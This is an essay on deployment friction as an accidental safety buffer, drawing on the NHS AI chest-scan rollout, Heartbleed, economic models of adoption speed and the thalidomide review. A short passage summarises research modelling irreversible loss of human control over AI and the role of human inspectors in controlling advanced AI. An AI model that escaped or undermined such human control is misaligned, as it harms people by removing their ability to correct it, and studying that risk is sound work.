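# Deployment friction as an unplanned safety buffer, and what removing it costs

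## What deployment friction is and why it can protect

In April 2014 security engineers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on. The bug let anyone on the internet read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. It existed only in versions released since March 2012, so organisations that had never got round to upgrading from older versions were unaffected.

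Deployment friction is anything that slows the move from a working technology to its wide use, whatever its purpose. Examples include a manufacturer's fear of lawsuits, the wait for a licence, and a hospital committee that seldom meets. The delay sometimes lets people find a fault before many are exposed to it. This protection is an unplanned safety buffer when nobody designed it and nobody is responsible for maintaining it. The value of these buffers has become a practical question now that AI systems can do paperwork, purchasing and software set-up themselves.

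### Where the friction comes from

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Legislatures and courts define the duty, and injured people enforce it by suing. Payment comes only after something has gone wrong, but liability delays the launch because the maker's lawyers and insurers first work out what a failure could cost. The maker may then test for longer, sell to fewer customers or drop the product.

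Licensing means that a product or person may not operate until an authority has approved it. The authority is usually a government agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. Waiting for approval delays the first lawful use of a finished product. An agency can also withdraw a licence later, which stops use that has already begun.

Institutional inertia is the slowness of organisations to change their procedures, contracts, staff and systems. The buyers themselves cause this delay, after the product is lawful and on sale. Much of the time goes on procurement, in which an organisation reviews, approves and buys a product, and on integration, in which it connects the product to its own data, software and procedures.

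In July 2023, for example, England's National Health Service launched a £21 million programme to bring AI tools for reading chest scans into 66 hospital trusts, the bodies that run local hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the rollout in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Regional networks assembled panels of radiologists, IT staff and other specialists, who wrote specifications and scored an average of 6.6 bids per network. Losing bidders asked for explanations, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. In some networks, every trust then signed its own contract. Technicians next connected the tool to each trust's imaging systems, which often differed between trusts, and tested it on old scans. Safety officers signed it off, staff took training, and the tool ran for a while in "shadow mode" before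 entering clinical use.

The programme's leaders had expected contracts by November 2023 and first use in December. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, contracts came in March, May and September 2024. The tools were working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

Some of these steps existed to protect patients, but much of the time was lost because staff were busy with winter patients, governance committees met rarely, and many trusts would not accept safety paperwork that did not fit their own templates. Suppliers had to show that they met the medical-device regulator's requirements before they could bid, so all of this came on top of licensing. Ramsay and colleagues do not report that the delay spared any patient a wrong diagnosis, and it lasted so long that they could not study how the tools performed in daily use. The case is good evidence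 of friction, but it does not show whether that friction acted as a safety buffer.

### From invention to diffusion

Dividing a technology's progress into stages helps show which part friction slows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, is the creation of products that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws and customs to change. In Narayanan's slides on the same thesis, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters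 are individuals who make simple apps with it.

Deployment friction barely affects invention. Licensing mainly restricts the adoption of finished products, inertia slows both adoption and diffusion, and fear of liability can slow a firm's work from product development onwards. Diffusion, the last stage, can take decades. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because they first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

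Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment rather than development. If they are right, a slow path from product to use gives society time even when laboratories move fast. But hospital committees and purchasing departments can't stop a system from doing serious harm while its developer is still testing it.

They also make the stronger claim that "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already apply where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or criminal justice. Regulation enforces many of these limits, for example through the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the strict requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications in which institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scoring and the prediction of child maltreatment.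 Most of these still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer machine-learning methods are rare, and the most modern ones absent, largely because complicated models are hard to check in advance for every condition they will meet.

Self-driving cars fit the claim too. Game-playing software such as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of driving and collecting data, because developers could not safely make each round much larger than the last. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence, which the two authors think was a large part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

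Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports their argument less clearly. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One reason was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not exist yet when a prediction was useful. The example does show, as Narayanan and Kapoor intend, why caution about complex models is sensible, but the tool still reached patients. Speed limits in medicine may be strong on average and still have gaps, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more empirical work on how long the lags are and what causes them. How fast AI spreads outside such settings is in dispute.

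This kind of friction mostly guards against accidents and bad products in the hands of ordinary users, and much less against deliberate misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption.

### Five ways friction can protect

Slowness is only part of what friction does. It can have at least five effects that bear on safety:

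- It can delay use. A family that drives its old car for another two years misses the new model's first recall.
- It can stagger adoption, so that early users reveal failures to later ones. Neighbours replace their boilers in different winters, and whoever buys a bad one warns the rest of the street.
- It can make somebody inspect the product. A pharmacist reads the doctor's prescription before handing over the pills.
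- It can cap the volume of decisions. A clerk who reads loan applications by hand can wrongly refuse only so many people in a day.
- It can keep the old method available. A shop that still has a cash drawer can go on selling when the card terminal fails.

Inspection can protect without slowing a process down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over advanced AI, uses the pharmacist as one of several examples, along with the scientific peer reviewer, the banking supervisor and the airline captain. It argues that the remedy in these fields was always a person with something to lose, placed at a fixed point in the process, rather than slower production. The paper concedes that such people fail. Reviewers have passed fraudulent work, supervisors have watched banks collapse, and at Tenerife a captain did not listen to his co-pilot. Still, if the argument is right, a faster process could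 keep the benefit of inspection as long as it kept the inspector. It could not keep the benefit of delay or staggered adoption in the same way, because these protect only by letting time pass.

One procedure can have several of these effects at once. In the English chest-scan programme, a human reader had to finish assessing each scan before looking at the AI tool's result, and the human reading took precedence. The rule made somebody check the tool. It also kept the old method in daily use, so a hospital could have switched the tool off without relearning how to read scans. But it limited the number of completed readings to what the staff could manage, even though the programme was meant to reduce backlogs.

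### Why the protection is often unplanned

Organisations that escaped Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, were protected by older or more conservative technology, not by any judgement about the faulty code. Netcraft's *Half a million widely trusted websites vulnerable to Heartbleed bug* reported that the flaw affected around 17% of the encrypted web servers with certificates from trusted authorities. Codenomicon, a security firm whose engineers were among those who found the flaw, wrote in *The Heartbleed Bug* that many large consumer sites were "saved by their conservative choice" of equipment and software, while smaller and more progressive services, and those that had upgraded to the best encryption, suffered most. The staff of one Vanderbilt University website wrote in their *Notice about "Heartbleed" SSL/TLS bug* that it was "pure luck" that their copy of OpenSSL was too old to contain the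 flaw.

They also warned that the site had run for years without funding, and that if another security problem arose they would have to shut it down immediately. The neglect that had protected them from one fault left them unable to deal with another. More widely, slow updating delayed improvements and repairs as well as faults. Security specialists had been urging people to adopt newer encryption because of earlier attacks on the old kind, so those who escaped Heartbleed by not upgrading had gone without that improvement. When the repair came out, the networked appliances that were slowest to take updates were likely to be among the last to get it.

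The protection that licensing gives is only partly unplanned, since an agency that reviews a medicine means to protect patients. But the agency usually does not plan how long the review will last, which may depend on staffing, backlogs or missing documents. Nor does it usually plan what will come to light in the meantime, as when harm from the sedative thalidomide emerged abroad during its American review. Part of the benefit of waiting is therefore accidental. Purchasing rules have less to do with safety. They exist mostly to get a fair price, prevent favouritism and settle who signs what.

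An unplanned protection can also disappear without anyone choosing to give it up. A manager who shortens an approval process from three months to three days will count the staff hours saved, but nobody is assigned to ask which faults used to surface during the longer process.

### Surden's precedent in privacy law

Legal theory has a close precedent for this. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, started from the familiar observation that law is only one of the things that restrain people, alongside prices, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world. All of them work by making some actions harder or less attractive. A fence is a physical restraint built on purpose, whereas a closed bag keeps its contents private because passers-by can't easily see through it. Surden calls undesigned restraints of this second kind "latent structural constraints".

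One of his examples is the paper court file. American court records have long been public, and many contain social security numbers and financial details. For most of that time, a stranger who wanted these details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. This was too laborious for anyone to do routinely and on a large scale. Once courts put searchable records on public websites, that labour was no longer necessary, and people lost the privacy it had given them.

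Surden's argument draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined one person's right in terms of other people's duty to refrain from something. Surden reasons that if something is so difficult or expensive that everybody refrains from it as reliably as they would under a statute, policymakers should ask whether people hold something very like a right. When a new technology removes the obstacle, the effect resembles repealing such a statute, except that a repeal is visible and somebody has to propose it.

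He adds that this sort of protection tends to fail abruptly. A speed limit deters drivers with the threat of a fine, but they can still break it. They can't exceed 100 miles per hour in a car whose computer prevents it. Physical and technical barriers are therefore stronger than law while they work, but they offer little protection once somebody finds an easy way around them, unless a law or norm backs them up.

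Friction is not good in itself, because the effort and expense that kept snoopers out of court files also kept out people with harmless or useful reasons to search. Surden therefore does not want lawmakers simply to rebuild every barrier that technology removes. He would have them ask, preferably before the technology has spread, what effort or expense it reduces, what unwanted behaviour that effort or expense was holding back, and what other restraint could stop that behaviour while allowing the rest.

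Surden's constraints differ from deployment friction in two ways. They prevent an intrusion almost completely for as long as it stays difficult or expensive, whereas friction mostly delays the use of a product that will arrive anyway. His cases also involve a protection people had come to expect, such as the privacy of a bag. Hardly anyone expects a slow purchasing department to keep them safe, so its protection is even easier to overlook.

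AI agents could reduce many of these kinds of friction at once. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets in which such agents act for people, predicts that they will dramatically reduce transaction costs, meaning the effort of searching for, negotiating and completing a deal. In *Levels of Friction*, the essayist Zvi Mowshowitz makes an argument about AI in general that is much like Surden's. He regards friction as bad by default, but thinks some of it is "load bearing". Courts can cope with lawsuits partly because suing is expensive and tiresome, and employers could once read every application because applying was a chore. He reports that AI-written applications have already made public job portals nearly useless in software hiring. He often suggests deliberately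 adding a different friction, ideally one that wastes less of people's time.

For AI agents, deployment friction is the work of finding a product, getting it approved, filling in the forms and connecting it to other systems. Listing these steps is much easier than identifying the failures they have been preventing, because no organisation had a reason to count those failures.

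## How delay reduces harm: a simple model and its limits

Suppose a new product has a hidden flaw, and r people start using it every month. The flaw harms each of them with probability p, but signs of harm appear only after a latency of L months. Somebody raises the alarm once k cases are visible, and it then takes a response time of R months to stop new people from starting. How many people will the flaw harm in all?

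It takes about k/p users to produce k cases. For those cases to be visible when the alarm goes up, these users must have started at least L months earlier. Another r·L people have started since, and r·R more will start before the response is complete. So the product reaches k/p + r·(L + R) people altogether, and it harms a fraction p of them:

total harmed = k + p·r·(L + R)

Slower uptake postpones the k cases but can't prevent them, because nobody raises the alarm until they have happened. The remaining p·r·(L + R) people took up the product while its harm was invisible or while somebody was trying to stop it. Their number falls in proportion to r, and it is the only part of the total that deployment friction can reduce by slowing uptake.

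The figures in this table are illustrative. They are calculated for a flaw that harms one user in 10,000 and an alarm that goes off after ten visible cases.

| Latency plus response time | 1,000,000 new users a month | 10,000 new users a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,210 people harmed | 22 people harmed |
| 0.1 month (three days) | 20 people harmed | about 10 people harmed |

If a harm takes a year to detect and stop, a rollout a hundred times slower spares almost 1,200 people. If it takes three days, the same slowdown spares about ten. Friction therefore helps most with harms that appear slowly, such as a building material that makes people ill long after they move in, and helps little with harms that users notice at once, such as an app that deletes their photographs.

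What counts as slow depends on how fast the product spreads. At a million new users a month, ten cases accumulate in about three days, so three days of latency and response time double the number of people harmed. ChatGPT spread much faster, reaching 100 million users two months after its launch (Gans, 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*). At that rate of 50 million new users a month, the three-day case in the table would end with 510 people harmed.

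Uptake is also seldom steady. If the number of users doubles at regular intervals, then by the same reasoning the number of people harmed is k, doubled once for each interval in L + R. If the alarm takes ten cases and latency and response together take a year, doubling every six months leads to 40 people harmed. Doubling every month leads to about 41,000, provided that there are enough potential customers for growth to continue at that rate.

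### Slowness that doesn't help

Postponing a release does not by itself reduce the harm in this formula. If paperwork holds a product back for a year and it then reaches a million people a month, the flaw still harms 1,210 people, but a year later. This kind of delay reduces harm only if someone discovers the flaw during that year, for instance because people elsewhere are already using the product.

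The friction that slows adoption can also slow the response to a flaw. Suppose the harm is visible at once, a million people adopt the product each month, and withdrawing it takes one month. The flaw then harms 110 people. If organisations adopt the product at a tenth of the speed but need ten months to withdraw it, because the same committees and contracts slow withdrawal too, the flaw still harms 110 people. Heartbleed posed this problem on appliances that were slow to update.

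A product may also never reach enough people for anyone to notice a flaw. If only 50,000 people use it, a flaw that harms one in 10,000 will harm about five of them, and an alarm that needs ten cases will never go off. The harm is small, but the same flaw may then turn up unrecognised in a more popular product.

### What waiting costs

Judged by harm alone, the best rollout is no rollout, so the calculation has to include the benefits that people miss.

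In the simplest case, the product is flawed with probability q, and any flaw becomes known at date T, however many people are using the product by then. Each case of harm causes a loss of h, and each user gains b per month of use. If the product turns out to be sound, the people who held back can all join at T.

Consider somebody who would have joined before T but waits. This person avoids an expected harm of q·p·h. If people would otherwise have joined evenly over the period, the average wait is T/2 months, which costs b·T/2 in missed benefits. Slowing the rollout therefore pays when

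q·p·h > b·T/2

Suppose, with numbers that are again purely illustrative, that a product has a 10% chance of a flaw that harms one user in 10,000, that each case costs $5 million, and that it takes a year to find out whether the flaw exists. Waiting saves each person $50 of expected harm. If the product is worth $5 a month, the average wait of six months costs $30, so waiting is worthwhile. If it is worth $20 a month, the wait costs $120 and people would do better to start at once. If it takes two years to find out, the average wait for the $5 product costs $60, so waiting is no longer worthwhile even then.

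This condition does not depend on the rate r, so in this simple model, if delaying one person's access is worthwhile, delaying everyone's is too. Real decisions are rarely all-or-nothing, partly because people differ in what they stand to gain or lose, and partly because the number of users often affects when a flaw is discovered.

### Does time reveal harm, or does use?

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of learning whether a technology is harmful. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, even if use does not grow. For example, researchers may run tests, or existing users may develop symptoms. Learning by doing comes from growing use. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while expanding use risks irreversibly spreading something dangerous.

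The formula for the number harmed includes both use and waiting, since k/p people have to use the product and L months then have to pass. The condition for slowing down includes only waiting. Much of the disagreement among economists about how fast society should adopt AI depends on whether they assume learning comes from use or from waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. In their model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector that has switched suffers damage in proportion to the new technology's quality, and some of those sectors can't switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots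 even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, by the same amount whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. Under these assumptions, adopting early provides no extra information about the risk and may be impossible to undo, so it is best to adopt gradually. If the sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, those that would suffer least adopt first, and adoption typically speeds up as confidence grows.

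In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if it does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance only to about 8%. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the potential damage grows along with the technology's quality, and because a few years' delay gives up little compared with a long and rich future. The result reverses for sectors in which the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces.

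The inputs partly explain why these periods are so long. The new technology starts no better than the old one and pulls ahead by only 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year, so there is little to gain from switching early. Half of the sectors that switch can never go back. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are. Their more durable argument is that firms left alone will adopt too fast, because each bears only part of the damage it may cause. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order if the sectors that could do the most harm to others have the least to lose themselves.

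### The case for going faster

Gans keeps much of this reasoning but assumes learning by doing, and finds that the prospect of learning often favours speed because faster use reveals harm sooner. This is also true in the simple model, where the alarm comes after L + k/(p·r) months. With a latency of six months and the illustrative figures used earlier, that is just over six months at a million new users a month and 16 months at 10,000.

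Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that have adopted it. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 3 in each. Without any learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below one third. Now suppose that the chance is 45% and that adoption is reversible. Adopting everywhere loses 0.35 on average in the first period, but it also shows whether the technology is harmful. Adoption then continues only if the technology is safe, which gives a 55% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. Without discounting the future, the expected gain over both periods is 0.20, so immediate full adoption is worthwhile even with a 45% chance of harm.

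If adoption is irreversible, the same pessimist should not adopt at all. Somebody who puts the chance of harm at 30% should adopt at first in somewhat over half of the possible uses, rather than everywhere, and then wait to learn more. But a planner who is only slightly pessimistic may still want some early adoption to learn from it, even if it is irreversible.

Gans also works through the case in which a laboratory can discover harm without any real-world use, which corresponds to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. When adoption is reversible, this kind of learning gives no reason either to hurry or to hold back in the first period. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly therefore rests on irreversibility as well as on learning by waiting. ("Reversible" here refers to adoption. A person whom the product injured in the meantime stays injured.)

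Both assumptions can be right about AI, but for different harms. Gans grants that laboratory learning works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as they do in use. He doubts that it works where the harm depends on how people respond. AI might discourage students by making their homework pointless, or help them by giving each a personal tutor, and a short test probably wouldn't show which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Lensman reply, in effect, that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives out instructions for a weapon, but they can't easily show what happens to a profession when all its juniors use AI.

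A fast rollout can also reveal harm sooner without harming fewer people. In the simple model, it reveals the harm ten months earlier but still harms at least as many people, because so many more join during the latency and the response. An early verdict can make up for this by letting everyone benefit from a sound product sooner and by warning the makers of similar products. Gans's two-period model leaves little room for the danger that many people join before the harm is known and acted on, because the news arrives in time for the next decision and the planner can act on it immediately. A harm with a latency of several periods would weaken his result.

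His model also makes the chance of discovery rise in step with adoption, so discovery is certain only after a full rollout. In the simple model, by contrast, 100,000 users are enough to produce ten cases, and the millions who follow add victims without making the alarm come sooner. If a small group of users can reveal almost as much as the whole population, learning by doing is a reason to start early but not to grow quickly. Gans seems to accept something close to this in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper commentary in which he expects some of AI's consequences to be hard to reverse and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

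### Testing first, and speed limits

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model such experiments in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who says the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn", and they propose shipping to a few people first. In their model, the chance of learning something from a test rises steeply with the first participants and more slowly after that. In one version of the formula, a test with a quarter of the participants needed for certainty has a 50% chance of producing an answer.

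A developer may run such a test unprompted, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. But a developer who bears only a small share of the harm its products do to others will tend to test on too many people and then release some products that do more harm than good.

The textbook remedy is to charge the developer for the damage. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, this works well if the developer and regulator agree on the odds of harm, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases anyway. A tax paid in advance could correct for the optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour limiting the first release to a test group, often called a sandbox, when the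 risk is uncertain enough. The regulator then uses the results either to allow general release or to order a withdrawal.

The plan depends on being able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, the regulator in their model can only allow or forbid the product at the outset. This is rather blunt, because a bad test result could still protect 99% of users even if nobody could take the product back from the first 1%. In Gans's version, release is irreversible only for those who have already adopted the product, which seems closer to most real cases.

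Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning at once. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The firm knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator and is keener to go ahead, either because others bear some of the harm or because it stands to gain more than the rest of society. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how keen it is.

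Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome that any rule can guarantee. This is a hard cap on the scale of the technology in each period, which changes with the regulator's own evidence. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes, because a firm that holds back despite having every reason to hurry has probably learned something worrying, and society should welcome its caution. If the firm is over-optimistic, the cap stops it at the scale the regulator would have chosen on its own evidence. The regulator also has no reason to abandon this rule later, and in their model no other rule combines this property with an equally good guarantee.

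The theorem leaves open how high the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. It also makes the demanding assumption that the regulator can work out the best path from its own evidence. Still, it shows why Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman needn't be settled before anyone acts. A cap that follows the evidence can rise after a successful trial or after a year without incident, whichever turns out to be more informative.

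### What the models leave out

The simple model and Gans's argument both rely on people learning from early cases. A single irreversible catastrophe has no early cases, because the first case is the whole disaster (k = 1 in the simple model).

The absence of early cases can also mislead. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo studied rare and extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash. As long as nothing happens, the developer grows slightly more confident, which may be enough to keep it going at each step even when a regulator with the same beliefs would prefer to stop. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research can then lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas a hard limit on research prevents this.

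In their 2026 paper, the same two economists say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their earlier result suggests caution here, because a period without significant harm provides a good deal of evidence about common harms but very little about rare, extreme ones.

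Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one such catastrophe, the irreversible loss of human control over AI, and shows that slowing down can make it more likely. Some of the risk comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up each month. Some also comes from each advance to a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability rises, not how fast. Slower progress therefore doesn't change the risk from the advances, but it adds months of exposure to existing models. At a steady risk of 1% a month, for example, the chance of catastrophe is about 11% over one year and 21% over two.

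In Gan's model, extra time helps only if somebody uses it for safety research, which makes every later AI system less dangerous. In a scenario based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developer instead puts all its computing power into safety research first and then follows the original development path with a delay, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Those figures assume that safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its own limits on risk and delay, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

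Deployment friction does little against this danger because it barely affects the training of stronger models. It may keep an existing model out of some organisations, which could reduce the monthly risk in a way that Gan doesn't consider. But a year's delay in signing a contract doesn't by itself fund a year of safety research.

The models also assume that somebody is looking for harm. A visible case counts towards the alarm only if someone connects it with the product and knows about the other cases. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that social harms from AI may be hard to measure and hard to trace to a particular model or developer.

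A flaw is harder to detect when the harm it causes resembles ordinary misfortune. Suppose that a flaw harms one user in 10,000 by causing a complaint that 1% of people suffer anyway. Among 10,000 users, it adds one case to about a hundred. Roughly nine million people would have to use the product before the extra cases stood out clearly from chance (by three standard deviations), and by then the flaw would have harmed 900 of them. A rollout of 10,000 new users a month would take 75 years to reach that number, while one of a million a month would take nine months. Gans's argument for speed is strong in this case, provided that somebody is counting the complaints. If nobody is, a faster rollout harms people sooner without making the flaw any easier to detect.

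Finally, ordinary friction does not adjust to evidence. The ideal speed limit rises after good news and stays the same after bad news, and Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal path speeds up after enough years without a disaster. A committee that meets every three months keeps to that schedule regardless of the evidence. Friction may also hold back the wrong uses. Acemoglu and Lensman would delay adoption in the sectors where it could do the most damage, whereas purchasing rules often delay the organisations with the most paperwork. The two groups may overlap if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the strictest limits already apply where mistakes are most serious.

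Some friction responds to evidence, as when an agency withdraws a licence or an insurer raises its price after a run of claims. People also learn during some of the delay that friction causes. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, describes the case for a pause as "a case for learning about those harms during the pause". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, similarly distinguishes running a pilot, which teaches a company how a product works in its own setting, from waiting, which keeps its options open but teaches it nothing about itself. A hospital that runs a scan-reading tool in shadow mode for six months can find out how often the tool errs on its own patients. If the contract is under legal review for those six months instead, the hospital can learn only from what has happened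 elsewhere.

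## Licensing: thalidomide and faster drug approval

People who defend slow drug regulation often begin with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960 but did not go on sale in the United States at the time. An FDA official kept asking for better evidence until news of the defects arrived from Germany. Her scepticism and the delay both protected American families. Faster licensing could keep the scepticism but would lose the delay, so it matters how much each contributed. The FDA's later history helps to show this, because a 1992 law led the agency to review most drugs to a deadline.

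### The review of thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. It came to outsell other sleeping pills in Europe, and its sellers also promoted it to pregnant women for morning sickness (Van Robays, 2016, *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*). In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

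Kelsey's *Autobiographical Reflections* describes what followed. The text comes from interviews and talks she gave between 1974 and 1993, so some of its dates are approximate.

The FDA had 60 days to respond to an application. If it raised no objection by then, approval was automatic and the company could start selling, even if the reviewer had forgotten the date. Kelsey understood that this had happened once. To prevent automatic approval, reviewers had to call the application incomplete and list its faults. The company could then send more material, which started another 60 days, and reviewers again needed a specific reason to extend the review.

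A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey, the medical officer, each reviewed the application. Any one of them could delay it, and at first all three did. It contained about thirty reports from doctors, many closer to testimonials than studies, and Merrell's claims for the drug went well beyond them. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and found mistakes in the company's translations of German documents. The pharmacologist noted that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so their surviving large doses unharmed might be weak evidence that the drug was safe for people.

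On 31 December 1960, the *British Medical Journal* published a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor, reporting nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. The damage caused painful tingling and was sometimes severe and possibly permanent. Kelsey saw the letter only in late January or early February, apparently because a mail strike had delayed the journal. European manufacturers already warned of the effect on their labels, but the FDA did not know about it.

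Kelsey asked Merrell for more information. Its representative, Joseph Murray, went to Europe and reported that the damage was not particularly serious and might be related to poor diet. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the problem and had not been open about it.

The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that fetuses and newborns can't process some drugs as adults do, and several medicines had harmed them. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months might injure a child in the womb. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy. The company was unwilling to do another study but offered to put a warning on the label.

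By then Merrell had missed one Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives, and was about to miss another. In September 1961 it brought its clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA. They criticised the agency until somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data to answer. On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug. A German doctor, Widukind Lenz, had linked it to babies born without arms, or with hands attached at the shoulder. Merrell withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

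### Judgement and luck

Murray had argued that any problem in pregnancy would already have come to light because so many people were using the drug. European doctors had noticed a rise in limb defects but had not yet connected it with thalidomide, and Kelsey did not know about the rise. She refused to treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety, a decision that would have been sound even if the drug had turned out to be harmless.

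But she did not foresee the harm that made the decision famous. She called her objections theoretical and remembered being very surprised by the news from Germany. The delay prevented limb defects, although nobody had intended it for that purpose.

The review could easily have ended sooner. Kelsey suspected that Merrell sent in a weak application because the drug was selling well in Europe and the company took approval for granted. A better application for the same drug might have satisfied her in 1960. Merrell was also willing to print warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage, and Kelsey recalled only that "for one reason or another" it never quite met the agency's demands. If it had met them in mid-1961, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale with a label telling pregnant women not to take it. The label would not have helped many of them, because the drug stops limbs from forming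 between about the 35th and 49th day of pregnancy, according to Van Robays, when some women don't yet know that they are pregnant.

Americans' biggest luck was that Europeans had started taking the drug three years earlier. If the FDA had let the first 60 days run out, sales would have begun in early November 1960, almost 13 months before Murray's message. The limbs form about eight months before birth, so the first affected American babies would have been born in the summer of 1961. By the end of November 1961, doctors could have seen only the harm from the first five months of sales. The babies of women who took the drug in the following eight months would not yet have been born. In the simple model, these women are the people who take up a product during its latency.

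So the American delay protected people because other countries did not delay, and the harm to thousands of European families provided the warning. If every country had waited a year and then started together, the wait would only have postponed the birth defects. Kelsey's questions might eventually have uncovered the danger through the pregnancy study that she wanted and Merrell would not do, but the protection would then have come from inspection rather than delay.

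### The comparison that Weicker got wrong

Uneven adoption gives later users a warning, and it also gives researchers a comparison group, which can help them find the cause of a harm.

According to Kelsey, a German researcher named Weicker suspected thalidomide before most of his colleagues did. He wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they too had seen more of these deformities, and only one, in Cincinnati, had. But Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale in America, as a letter from the German manufacturer also suggested. He reasoned that if the drug caused the defects, they should have been appearing all over the United States, so he discounted it as the cause.

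If he had known that Merrell was still waiting for approval, the same replies would have been evidence against thalidomide. If the drug was to blame, a country where it was not yet on sale should have had no general rise in deformities. The exception would also have made sense, because Merrell was based in Cincinnati and was already supplying the drug to doctors for trials, and one of its own investigators had delivered deformed babies.

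Kelsey hedges parts of this story and does not say how much delay the mistake caused. Even so, a comparison between places that have a product and places that don't is useless or misleading if the person making it is wrong about which is which. Licensing can help by creating a public record of when sales became lawful, but that record does not capture use outside the licence.

### More than a thousand doctors

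Thalidomide had reached American patients without approval. The law allowed a company to give an unlicensed drug to doctors for testing. Merrell's application named thirty or forty such doctors, but the FDA learned in April 1962 that the company had supplied more than 1,000. In instructions to its salesmen, which the agency obtained later, Merrell described thalidomide as virtually approved and presented the handouts as a way to familiarize doctors with it. The company had told many of the doctors that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental, and some of the doctors did not properly understand this either.

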